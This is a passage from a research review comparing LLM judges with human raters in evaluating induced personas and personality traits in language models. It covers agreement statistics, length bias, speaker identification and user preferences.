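| Shows expert depth | 0.76–0.78 | 0.84–0.89 |
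| Completes the procedure the task needs | 0.73–0.78 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Gets facts in the field right | 0.69–0.80 | 0.78–0.84 |
| Avoids unsupported specifics, such as invented statistics | 0.49–0.63 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Keeps earlier commitments in later turns | 0.43–0.57 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Uses a suitable tone and genre | 0.36–0.54 | 0.37–0.48 |
| Keeps the same style throughout | 0.06–0.51 | 0.36–0.69 |

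Agreement was weakest on tone and on consistency of style, where the annotators also disagreed with one another. It was highest on embodiment of the role, which Ji and colleagues also class as a style criterion, so style isn't always hard to agree on. They suggest that the assigned role gives everyone something definite to check the answer against. With "suitable tone", each reader has to decide what would be suitable. This further supports listing concrete signs of each trait in the criteria.

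The annotators and the judge used the same checklist, so their agreement shows whether the judge applied the items correctly, not whether the items were the right ones. If the checklist left out something that readers notice in a good persona, the judge and the annotators would both ignore it and still agree.

Raters can also agree closely on individual items and still disagree about which condition is better. Ji and colleagues had four judges from different developers score the same 200 pairs with the same checklists, and calculated how much the assigned role changed each score. All four found that it improved procedural completeness, by 0.49 to 0.63 points. The main judge and the annotators had agreed well on factual correctness, but the role's effect on it was so small that the four judges disagreed on its direction, with estimates of +0.08, +0.02, −0.07 and −0.15. On keeping earlier commitments,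 two judges found gains of about 0.1 and two found losses of 0.40 and 0.45.

### Four answers ranked by people and judges

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, had both people and LLM judges rank four anonymous answers from best to worst. The answers came from four versions of one small model, which the researchers had trained to suit particular users. The versions differed only in their training labels. Each label recorded which of two answers a user would prefer. One version learned entirely from correct labels, while the other three had correct labels for 20% of the comparisons and a model's guesses for the rest. The researchers chose that 20% at random for one version, by the model's uncertainty for another, and by WAPA, the paper's own method, for the third.

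Thirteen people produced 128 rankings without ties, covering 96 combinations of a user profile and a question. Here the persona described the user asking the question. The raters considered whether each answer was correct and useful and whether it made good use of the profile.

| Who is compared | Combinations | Pairs in the same order | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
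| DeepSeek and people | 96 | 53.7% | 24.4% |
| Qwen and people | 32 | 55.6% | 25.4% |
| GLM and people | 32 | 55.2% | 26.2% |
| Random rankings | | 50.0% | 25.0% |

People's rankings agreed with each other no more often than random rankings would. Only 20 combinations had more than one rater, so the margin of error on the agreement rate is about 11 percentage points, but even the top of that range, 59%, would be low.

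In one printed example, an 82-year-old tribal elder who likes affordable things and wants to support the local economy asks which musical instrument to learn. All four versions of the answer recommend a drum and mention ceremonies, storytelling and the low cost. The WAPA version adds that learning or teaching within the community would support the local economy, and the version with all the correct labels suggests buying from local artisans. A rater has to put these four answers in strict order, but the instructions give no rule for whether a passing mention of the economy matters more than a clearer explanation.

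Across all 96 combinations, people gave the WAPA version a mean rank of 2.30 and the fully labelled version 2.31, ahead of 2.65 for the uncertainty version and 2.75 for the random one. By the Friedman test, differences this large are unlikely to arise by chance (the statistic is about 9.2, and the threshold is 7.8). DeepSeek ranked the random version first, but its four mean ranks all lay between 2.42 and 2.56, and the Friedman statistic is below 1. Its rankings showed almost no difference between versions that people, taken together, could tell apart, so it would be misleading to say that DeepSeek reversed the human order.

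When Ding and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, DeepSeek put 75% of pairs in the same order as before, although its first choice changed for 42 of the 96 combinations. Its preferences were thus fairly stable rather than simple guesses, but people mostly didn't share them. Ding and colleagues also tried three alternative prompts on smaller sets, and none raised agreement with people.

In another test, DeepSeek chose between two answers from the dataset the researchers had used to train their models, and picked the one marked as the user's preference 79% of the time. This rate is much higher, but the preferences in that dataset were synthetic, and they may be easier for a judge to predict than the opinions of real readers.

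### Averages for 25 models

Contreras compared the LLM judges' average ratings of each model with people's average ratings. The behaviours come from a questionnaire about how language models act and don't correspond to the Big Five. The last column of the table shows the reliability of the human averages, which is the correlation expected with a second panel of the same size rating the same models.

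| Behaviour | Judges and people | Two panels of people |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness: cautious, refuses ambiguous requests | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Responsiveness: adapts and engages | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Boldness: original, confident, opinionated | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity: adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Deference: stays in scope, withholds judgment | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.44 |

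The judges predicted the human averages about as well as another panel of people would have, although their average correlation of 0.51 is well below the 0.91 from *PERSONA*. The panel's averages were noisy, with a median of 37 ratings per model spread over many different answers. The models also weren't steered to exaggerate the differences between them. With only 25 models, the average correlation could plausibly lie between 0.28 and 0.66.

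People rated guardedness more reliably than any other behaviour, and the judges matched them best on it. Deference ranked lowest on both measures, and its correlation could easily be zero. A plausible reason is that caution often shows in what a model writes, while withholding judgment means leaving something out.

#### How much the judges rely on length

The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Part of that gap comes from noise in the human averages, which lowers their correlation with any other measure. Correcting for this noise would raise the human figure to about 0.79, not far below the judges'.

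Comparing how closely the ratings followed different features gives better evidence. People's verbosity ratings followed the number of disclaimers (0.41) almost as closely as they followed length (0.44), while the judges' ratings followed length (0.87) much more closely than disclaimers (0.48). Noise would weaken both human figures in the same proportion, so it can't explain this difference. The judges do seem to give length more weight than people do, though the estimates are uncertain with so few models.

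The judges didn't rely on length for every behaviour. Their responsiveness ratings correlated only weakly with length, formatting and exclamation marks, with no correlation above 0.16, so a judge that favours long answers on one trait may not do so on another. Length is harder to interpret for extraversion because talkativeness is part of the trait. A longer answer may be more extraverted, or the judge may be responding only to its length. Comparing answers of similar length would help to separate the two.

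#### Models' descriptions of themselves

People and LLM judges agreed with each other far better than either agreed with the models' own questionnaire answers. The average correlation with self-report was 0.09 for people and 0.13 for judges. Noise in people's ratings doesn't fully explain their weak result, because guardedness was the behaviour they rated most reliably, and its correlation with self-report was −0.14. For example, Llama 4 Maverick's questionnaire answers placed it slightly below the average model in guardedness, while people rated it well above average.

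For responsiveness, self-report correlated with the judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's at only 0.18. A researcher who checked the questionnaire against LLM judges alone would have concluded that it worked fairly well. Contreras found that the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks. The result is only suggestive, since it comes from one of five behaviours and barely passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.04), but it is a good reason not to use one language model's output as the only check on another's.

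### What predicts agreement

These studies report agreement in different units, which makes the differences between their results look larger or smaller than they are. The next table converts the correlations into the share of pairs that the judge and people would put in the same order, using the bell-curve assumption from earlier. The table leaves out Ji and colleagues' result because kappa for checklist items can't be converted this way.

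| Study | What the evaluators compared | Judge and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izawa and colleagues | answers at least 50 points apart | 93% | not reported |
| Moskvoretskii and colleagues | texts more than 50 points apart | 91% | not reported |
| *PERSONA* | answers at four steering strengths | about 86%, against a panel average | not reported |
| Shoaeinaeini and colleagues | dialogues from different conditions, ties left out | 76% | 65% |
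| Contreras | average behaviour of 25 models | about 67% | about 65%, between panels |
| Ding and colleagues | four answers from similar models | 54% to 56% | 48% |

Agreement falls as the answers become more alike. The studies also differ in their judges, raters and questions, so the table alone can't prove that the smaller gap between answers is the cause. But the calculation for extreme pairs predicts the same pattern, and the 2024 comparison of five induction methods found it with the same judge and raters throughout, when only the gap varied.

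The last column gives no rate of agreement between people for any of the three highest figures. Where researchers did measure it, the judge agreed with people at least about as often as people agreed with one another. This also holds for the kappa values from Ji and colleagues. But a judge can agree with people that often and still miss what they notice on average, as DeepSeek did with the four versions of one model.

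Averaging raises agreement when the errors are random. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues had Gemma 4 and GPT-5-mini rate how well the booking model adapted to each customer. The two judges' raw scores correlated at only 0.15, partly because GPT-5-mini gave much higher marks to models that had no information about the customer's personality. But when the researchers averaged the results for each trait and measured how much scores rose once the booking model knew the trait, the two judges' results correlated at 0.92. The judges agreed about which traits produced the largest improvements even though they disagreed about what deserved a given score. A study that uses several judges should therefore compare methods using each judge's scores separately before combining the results.

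Agreement also depends on the trait. People seem to rate a trait more reliably when it is concrete, meaning that it produces something in the text a reader can point to. This is different from being easy to count, since people rated verbosity, the most countable behaviour in the study of 25 models, less reliably than guardedness.

Traits that show mainly as an absence are hard to judge for this reason. In the booking dialogues, the judges named the three most visible of ten traits in each customer. They named introversion for 28% of the introverted customers, when random choice would give 30%, and closedness for only 3% of the closed ones. These customers wrote about seven words a turn, while customers with other traits averaged from about 12 to 37. No human readers did the same task, so we don't know whether people would have recognised a quiet customer as introverted. In a study of Big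 Five poles, agreement is likely to be lower for introversion and closedness, so the questions should give people with those traits something to say.

Clear criteria help most when a trait is hard to see. The evidence from the checklists is fairly strong because the same annotators and judge did well on some criteria and badly on others. It would be stronger if someone had tested the same trait with and without a checklist.

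For a new study of induction methods, a reasonable guess is 65% to 80% agreement on individual pairs, and less for the closest methods. The rates above 90% are a suitable benchmark only if the methods are very unequal. Researchers could measure the rate instead of guessing by grouping their pairs by the gap between the judge's scores, having people compare 50 pairs from each group, and reporting the agreement for each group. Readers could then look up the rate for a gap as small as the one between the two methods they care about.

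## What each method shows about persona quality

A high agreement rate shows that people and an LLM judge gave similar answers to the same question. In most studies of induction methods, that question is how strongly a trait shows, which is only one part of persona quality. In the usual set-up, people rank single responses by trait strength and a judge scores the same trait from 1 to 5. The table shows how much this set-up reveals about each part of persona quality.

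| Part of persona quality | Human ranking | Judge's score | A more direct measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the trait | which answer shows more of it | roughly how much, until scores near the maximum | both together |
| Naturalness | little, and exaggeration may win | little, and exaggeration may score 5 | asking whether a real person could have written the answer |
| Fit to the situation | little | little, and suitable restraint may lose points | asking what this person would do here |
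| Consistency over a conversation | nothing | nothing | rating whole conversations |
| Usefulness | nothing | nothing | checking whether the answer did the task |
| Whether users like it | nothing | nothing | letting users choose |

### A closed persona writes a fairy tale

These qualities conflict in Wei and colleagues' fairy-tale example, where the prompt asks a persona low in openness for a vivid tale about a magical creature that helps someone in exchange for stories.

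- *Simple prompt*: the speaker sighs, agrees to try, and tells a proper story. A girl called Lily befriends a winged horse with iridescent feathers. When a drought comes, she has to choose between sharing her most precious story and keeping it secret. The speaker then asks to move on.
- *NPTI*: the speaker, "just a regular guy", grumbles about fancy tales and tells a thin one about "a young girl named Timid Tom" who gets stuck in a tree. The plot soon gives way to the speaker's own worries about making decisions.
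- *IRIS*: there is no creature and no plot. The speaker complains about people who ask for favours and thinks it may be better to stick with the familiar. The last sentence expresses the hope that this still counts as a fairy tale.

Wei and colleagues prefer the IRIS refusal because the speaker in the other two answers claims to dislike imaginative work and then does it anyway. This criticism is fair for the simple prompt, whose story could have come from anyone without the sighs. It is less convincing for NPTI, whose story is about as unimaginative as one would expect from a reluctant storyteller.

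Evaluators could order these answers quite differently depending on the question they had to answer.

| Question | Plausible order, best first (author's reading) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| How closed does the speaker sound? | IRIS, NPTI, simple prompt | IRIS avoids the imaginative task altogether |
| How fluent is the text? | simple prompt, IRIS, NPTI | Timid Tom is "her" in one sentence and "him" in another |
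| How helpful is the answer? | simple prompt, NPTI, IRIS | only the simple prompt delivers the story the user wanted |

The simple prompt ranks last on one question and first on the other two. IRIS scores reasonably well on fluency because the PersonalityBench fluency judge doesn't receive the question.

Even the order for closedness is debatable, because the IRIS speaker, who resents having to be "nice and agreeable", may sound more disagreeable than closed. An evaluator told to judge only openness can't record this difference and may count grumpiness as closedness. Scoring all five traits, as Nagao and colleagues did, would show whether a method produced the intended trait or only grumpiness.

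In the IRIS study, the people and the judge used the same trait descriptions, which covered the trait but not the task, so both could overlook whether a response did what the user asked. If both ranked IRIS first in the fairy tale example, their agreement would be genuine, but the user would still have no fairy tale. More raters or a second judge with the same criteria wouldn't help.

The omission could affect the study's main result, since IRIS's lead over NPTI in the judge's scores depended on openness. If closed answers scored well partly by avoiding the task, some of that lead comes from unhelpful answers. Counting how often each method's closed answers did what the user asked would show whether this happened, but Wei and colleagues don't report this. They acknowledge a trade-off between expressing a personality and completing a task, and suggest the right balance depends on the application.

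A different question would have avoided much of the problem. Most PersonalityBench questions ask what the respondent would feel or do. If this one had asked how the respondent would react to a request for a fairy tale, a closed persona could have expressed its reluctance and still answered fully.

### Strong, natural and fitting

An evaluator who judges only how strongly a response expresses a trait has no reason to mark down a caricature. IRIS's extraverted answer to the party question ends with "Let's keep the PARTY GOING!!!" three times in a row. Wei and colleagues list "exaggerated emotional expression" among the answer's human-like features. People do shout this at parties, but few would write it three times when asked how they feel. Readers could rank responses for naturalness if they were asked about it separately.

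Scores have an advantage when the aim is a moderate persona. If a developer wants a fairly extraverted assistant, a 5 is too high, and the developer needs to know how far the perceived level is from the intended one. The combined PersonalityBench score doesn't measure this distance because higher is always better. An ordinary ranking doesn't either, though readers could rank answers by how closely they match a description of the intended persona.

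Fit to the situation raises a similar problem. IRIS rests on the idea that a trait should show differently in different situations, yet the judge's score treats any weakening of the trait as a loss. When Wei and colleagues broke down IRIS's scores by topic, neuroticism was weakest in questions about history and nostalgia, about 1.6 standard deviations below average. They suggest that factual topics draw calmer answers. An anxious person may well be calm about the Roman Empire, so the lower score could mean that the persona suited the topic. It could also mean that the method failed on those questions, and the score can't distinguish the two. (With only three questions per topic for each trait, it may also be chance.)

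Nagao and colleagues found something similar in their simulated electronics shop. When the model played a shop assistant, its overall personality profile changed little from one assigned trait to another, except when the prompt made it neurotic. The personas may have been appropriately professional, as real shop assistants with different personalities are, or the role may have suppressed the trait. To decide, someone would have to read the conversations and judge whether, for example, a shop assistant high in openness would behave that way.

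### Consistency over a conversation

Rankings of single answers can't show whether a persona lasts. The variance reported in the PersonalityBench studies doesn't show it either, because it measures how much scores differ between answers to separate questions.

*LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) evaluated much longer interactions, in which LLMs played the clients, lawyers and judges in simulated Chinese civil lawsuits, from the first consultation to the appeal. A panel of 217 people with a legal background and one LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated how consistently each role behaved, using the same criteria and a ten-point scale.

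| Role | Average from people | Average from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 8.96 | 7.73 |
| Lawyer | 9.04 | 9.19 |
| Courtroom judge | 8.93 | 9.48 |

Zuo and colleagues attribute the differences between human and Claude scores mainly to Claude being stricter, and treat its scores as cautious lower bounds. This fits the client scores, but Claude rated the other two roles higher than people did. The researchers suggest that people were more tolerant of clients who sounded legally informed. Claude may have been right to mark these clients down for slipping out of character, or it may have penalized legal knowledge that the simulation deliberately gave some of them. Reading the transcripts could show which explanation is right, but the average scores are not enough to tell.

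The human raters' scores clustered near the top of the scale, as LLM judges' scores often do. Across the whole study, which included ratings of legal procedure, 73% of the 18,992 human ratings were 9 or higher.

### Can judges tell who is speaking?

An evaluator has to connect what is said with who is saying it to judge whether a speaker stays in character. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs can do this. Each question shows two turns of dialogue from a novel, screenplay or educational video and names only the first speaker. The model reads profiles of four or five candidates and estimates how likely each is to be the second speaker.

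To make the test hard, the researchers chose wrong candidates whose profiles resembled the correct speaker's, and dropped every question on which the model Qwen-max gave the correct speaker a probability above 50%. That left 28,565 questions out of more than 110,000.

| Evaluator | Correct speaker |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (the judge in the IRIS study) | 40.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% |
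| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% |
| 20 people, on 50 selected questions | 90.8% |

In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and someone replies that Harry is getting obsessed with Malfoy. Most readers would guess that the speaker is Ron. A later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75% and Ron 10%, because the measured tone seemed unlike Ron. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models rely too much on how a line sounds and too little on who is talking to whom, and why. A judge with this bias might not detect when a persona's replies keep its slang but no longer fit its goals.

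The 68.8% and 90.8% scores aren't directly comparable because people answered only questions that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong, while the models answered the full set. Zhou and colleagues argue that this makes the human result more impressive, but questions that are hard for a model aren't necessarily hard for people. The result does show that people find some questions easy even when a capable model answers them confidently and wrongly. Some questions are also flawed, such as one that lists "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as different candidates.

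All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and scores were rising fast. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 scored 17 points higher than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The best current models are much stronger, so 68.8% is a poor guide to what they would score.

Zhou and colleagues regard identifying the speaker as a basic requirement for judging role-play. That is reasonable for named characters in a conversation, but it matters less for the Big Five studies, where the judge reads one answer from one speaker. A model could recognise anxiety well in such an answer even if it confuses characters in a conversation.

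The results offer some help in choosing a judge. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, scored 54.0%, compared with 37.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model of the same size. Extra training on role-play data made ByteDance's models worse at the task, so a model that is good at playing characters is not necessarily good at judging them.

### Usefulness and liking

A convincing persona can make a model less accurate. Wei and colleagues tested IRIS on GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. The model solved 78.8% of them without a persona, 69.3% with a closed persona and 70.4% with an unconscientious one. With a disagreeable persona it scored slightly higher, at 79.8%. Wei and colleagues describe the overall decline as marginal, but a 9.5-point drop would matter to anyone relying on the answers, and evaluators who judged only how closed the answers sounded would miss it.

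Users may also dislike a persona that everyone recognises. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) separates recognising a trait from preferring an answer. It uses three datasets of paired responses in which people had already picked the one they preferred. The pairs come from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots; PRISM, which covers controversial topics; and MultiPref, which combines the choices of experts and non-experts. For each of 40 traits, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which response in a pair showed more of the trait, or judged that the trait didn't apply. The table shows how often people preferred the response with more of the trait.

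| The response that... | Chatbot Arena | PRISM | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| is friendlier | 53% | 62% | 71% |
| is more polite | 51% | 63% | 71% |
| is more enthusiastic | 59% | 56% | 73% |
| expresses more emotion | 58% | 50% | 72% |

(These are the author's calculations from the published kappa values. They leave out ties and pairs to which the trait didn't apply.)

Visitors to Chatbot Arena chose the politer response about half the time, so a judge that identified the politer response perfectly would predict their choices only about as well as chance. In MultiPref, the politer response won seven times out of ten. A researcher therefore can't assume that users will prefer a response because it expresses a trait well, or that one group's preference will hold in another.

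Preferences also varied by task. In Chatbot Arena, people tended to favour concise responses for professional emails and long ones for song lyrics, so they might like a talkative persona when writing a song but find it annoying when writing to a client.

The trait labels contain some errors. One researcher labelled ten traits in 100 pairs without seeing the models' verdicts, and Gemini chose the same response 86% of the time on average when both marked the trait as relevant. Random mistakes would pull the percentages in the table towards 50%, so the true preferences may be somewhat stronger. Such mistakes probably don't explain why the three collections differ so much.

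### A winner among poor answers

A ranking always produces a winner, even if the reader dislikes every answer. All four methods in the IRIS ranking were designed to produce a persona, so the results can't show whether readers would have preferred an answer with no persona.

Including the plain model's answer in each set would help show whether the persona improves the response. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) made this kind of comparison for replies tailored to facts about the user. People rated their preference between each tailored reply and a generic one, and judged 54.6% of the tailored replies no better. Ranking only the five models' tailored replies against one another would have identified a top model, but not shown that tailoring often failed to help.

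A persona study could do the same by adding an unsteered answer and asking about naturalness and helpfulness as well as the trait. The unsteered answer would usually rank lower on trait strength. If it ranked higher than a method's answer on both naturalness and helpfulness, the method's trait expression would have to be worth giving users less natural and less helpful answers.

The result still depends on which answer is used as the reference. Findeis and colleagues compared six models with GPT-4o and found that Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly wordier than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much wordier. With Gemini as the reference, Claude would probably have looked concise. Researchers who want comparable results across studies should use the same reference model and report its version.

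### Judges that agree with one another

Zhang, Liu and August found that LLM judges can agree closely with one another and still disagree with people. They extracted facts about real users from old chats, for example that a user is a Java developer. Three people and five LLMs decided whether each fact should influence the reply to a new request, in 3,969 combinations.

| Who is compared | Average agreement (kappa) |
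|---|---|
| LLMs with each other | 0.60 |
| People with each other | 0.43 |
| LLMs with people | 0.30 |

People marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the LLMs marked 40% to 60%.

The LLMs may have followed the instructions more literally than people did. The instructions defined a fact as relevant if it would affect the reply in any way. That definition could cover almost anything, and it was a poor description of what people wanted. One small model labelled a user's creativity relevant to a simple factual question because the reply could draw a connection with creative processes. People seem to have applied the definition with more common sense.

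Changing the prompt helped only a little, but training worked better. A small Qwen model's selections matched the majority human view 27% of the time before it was trained on people's verdicts and 61% of the time afterward.

All five LLMs were also too generous when they rated the finished replies, giving the tailored ones higher average ratings than people did. Several open models gave higher ratings to replies that mentioned a fact outright, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning...". These phrases barely affected people's ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave lower ratings to replies that used them.

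Judges might similarly reward a persona for describing its own personality. NPTI's fairy tale calls its speaker "just a regular guy", which is an easily spotted sign of closedness but adds little to what the behaviour already shows. A researcher could test for this by deleting speakers' descriptions of themselves and having both the judge and people score the answers again. If the judge's scores fall much more than people's, the judge is relying too heavily on those descriptions.

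For the finished replies, the judges' inflated average ratings are stronger evidence against them than their low correlations with people's ratings. The best judge's ratings had a correlation of only about 0.37 with people's, but two people's ratings correlated at about 0.33. The annotators were also judging on behalf of strangers whose chats they had read about, and the real users might have disagreed with them.

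### The case for judges

Many of these problems come from asking too few questions, and adding questions takes little extra work with an LLM judge. The judge could have checked whether each closed persona wrote its fairy tale with one more prompt, while human rankers would have had to read every answer again.

Judges can also cover far more material than human annotators. Findeis and colleagues used a judge to analyse 40 traits in 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, but had the resources for only one person to label ten traits in 100 of them. A judge can also assess saved responses in new ways. In 2025, Chatbot Arena tested an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the public release. Findeis and colleagues no longer had access to that version, but they ran their judge on its saved responses. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, the experimental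 version scored 0.95 for enthusiasm relative to the public one.

There is good evidence that LLMs can recognise personality in ordinary writing and speech. In *Assessing Personality Using Zero-Shot Generative AI Scoring of Brief Open-Ended Text*, Wright and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial LLMs score people's Big Five traits from their streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched the people's own questionnaire results about as well as other people's ratings usually do, or better. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, so the models had picked up more than how people talk.

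Nagao and colleagues cite this study to support their use of an LLM judge, describing LLM ratings as comparable to those of people who know the person well. That comparison is indirect. According to the University of Michigan news release *Say what's on your mind*, the study compared the models' scores with self-reports, then compared that agreement with what other research has found between self-reports and acquaintances' ratings. It did not test the models against friends or family.

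An older study, *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), did make the direct comparison. Facebook users' friends filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire about them, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the users' traits from their online activity. The friends' ratings correlated with the users' self-reports at 0.30 on average, and with the estimates from GPT-3.5 at 0.27 and GPT-4 at 0.28. The models' estimates therefore matched the friends' ratings almost as well as the self-reports did, although none of the correlations is high.

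For conscientiousness, the models' ratings agreed more with the friends' ratings than either did with the users' own. This suggests that models and human observers may use some of the same signs, which is encouraging for research on perceived personality.

Both studies concern real people, whose personalities are mostly moderate and who weren't trying to display a particular trait. A judge that rates personality accurately from diaries has probably learned what anxious or sociable people tend to write about. It may still give the same score of 5 to a believable anxious person and to a caricature of one, and neither study tested whether it does.
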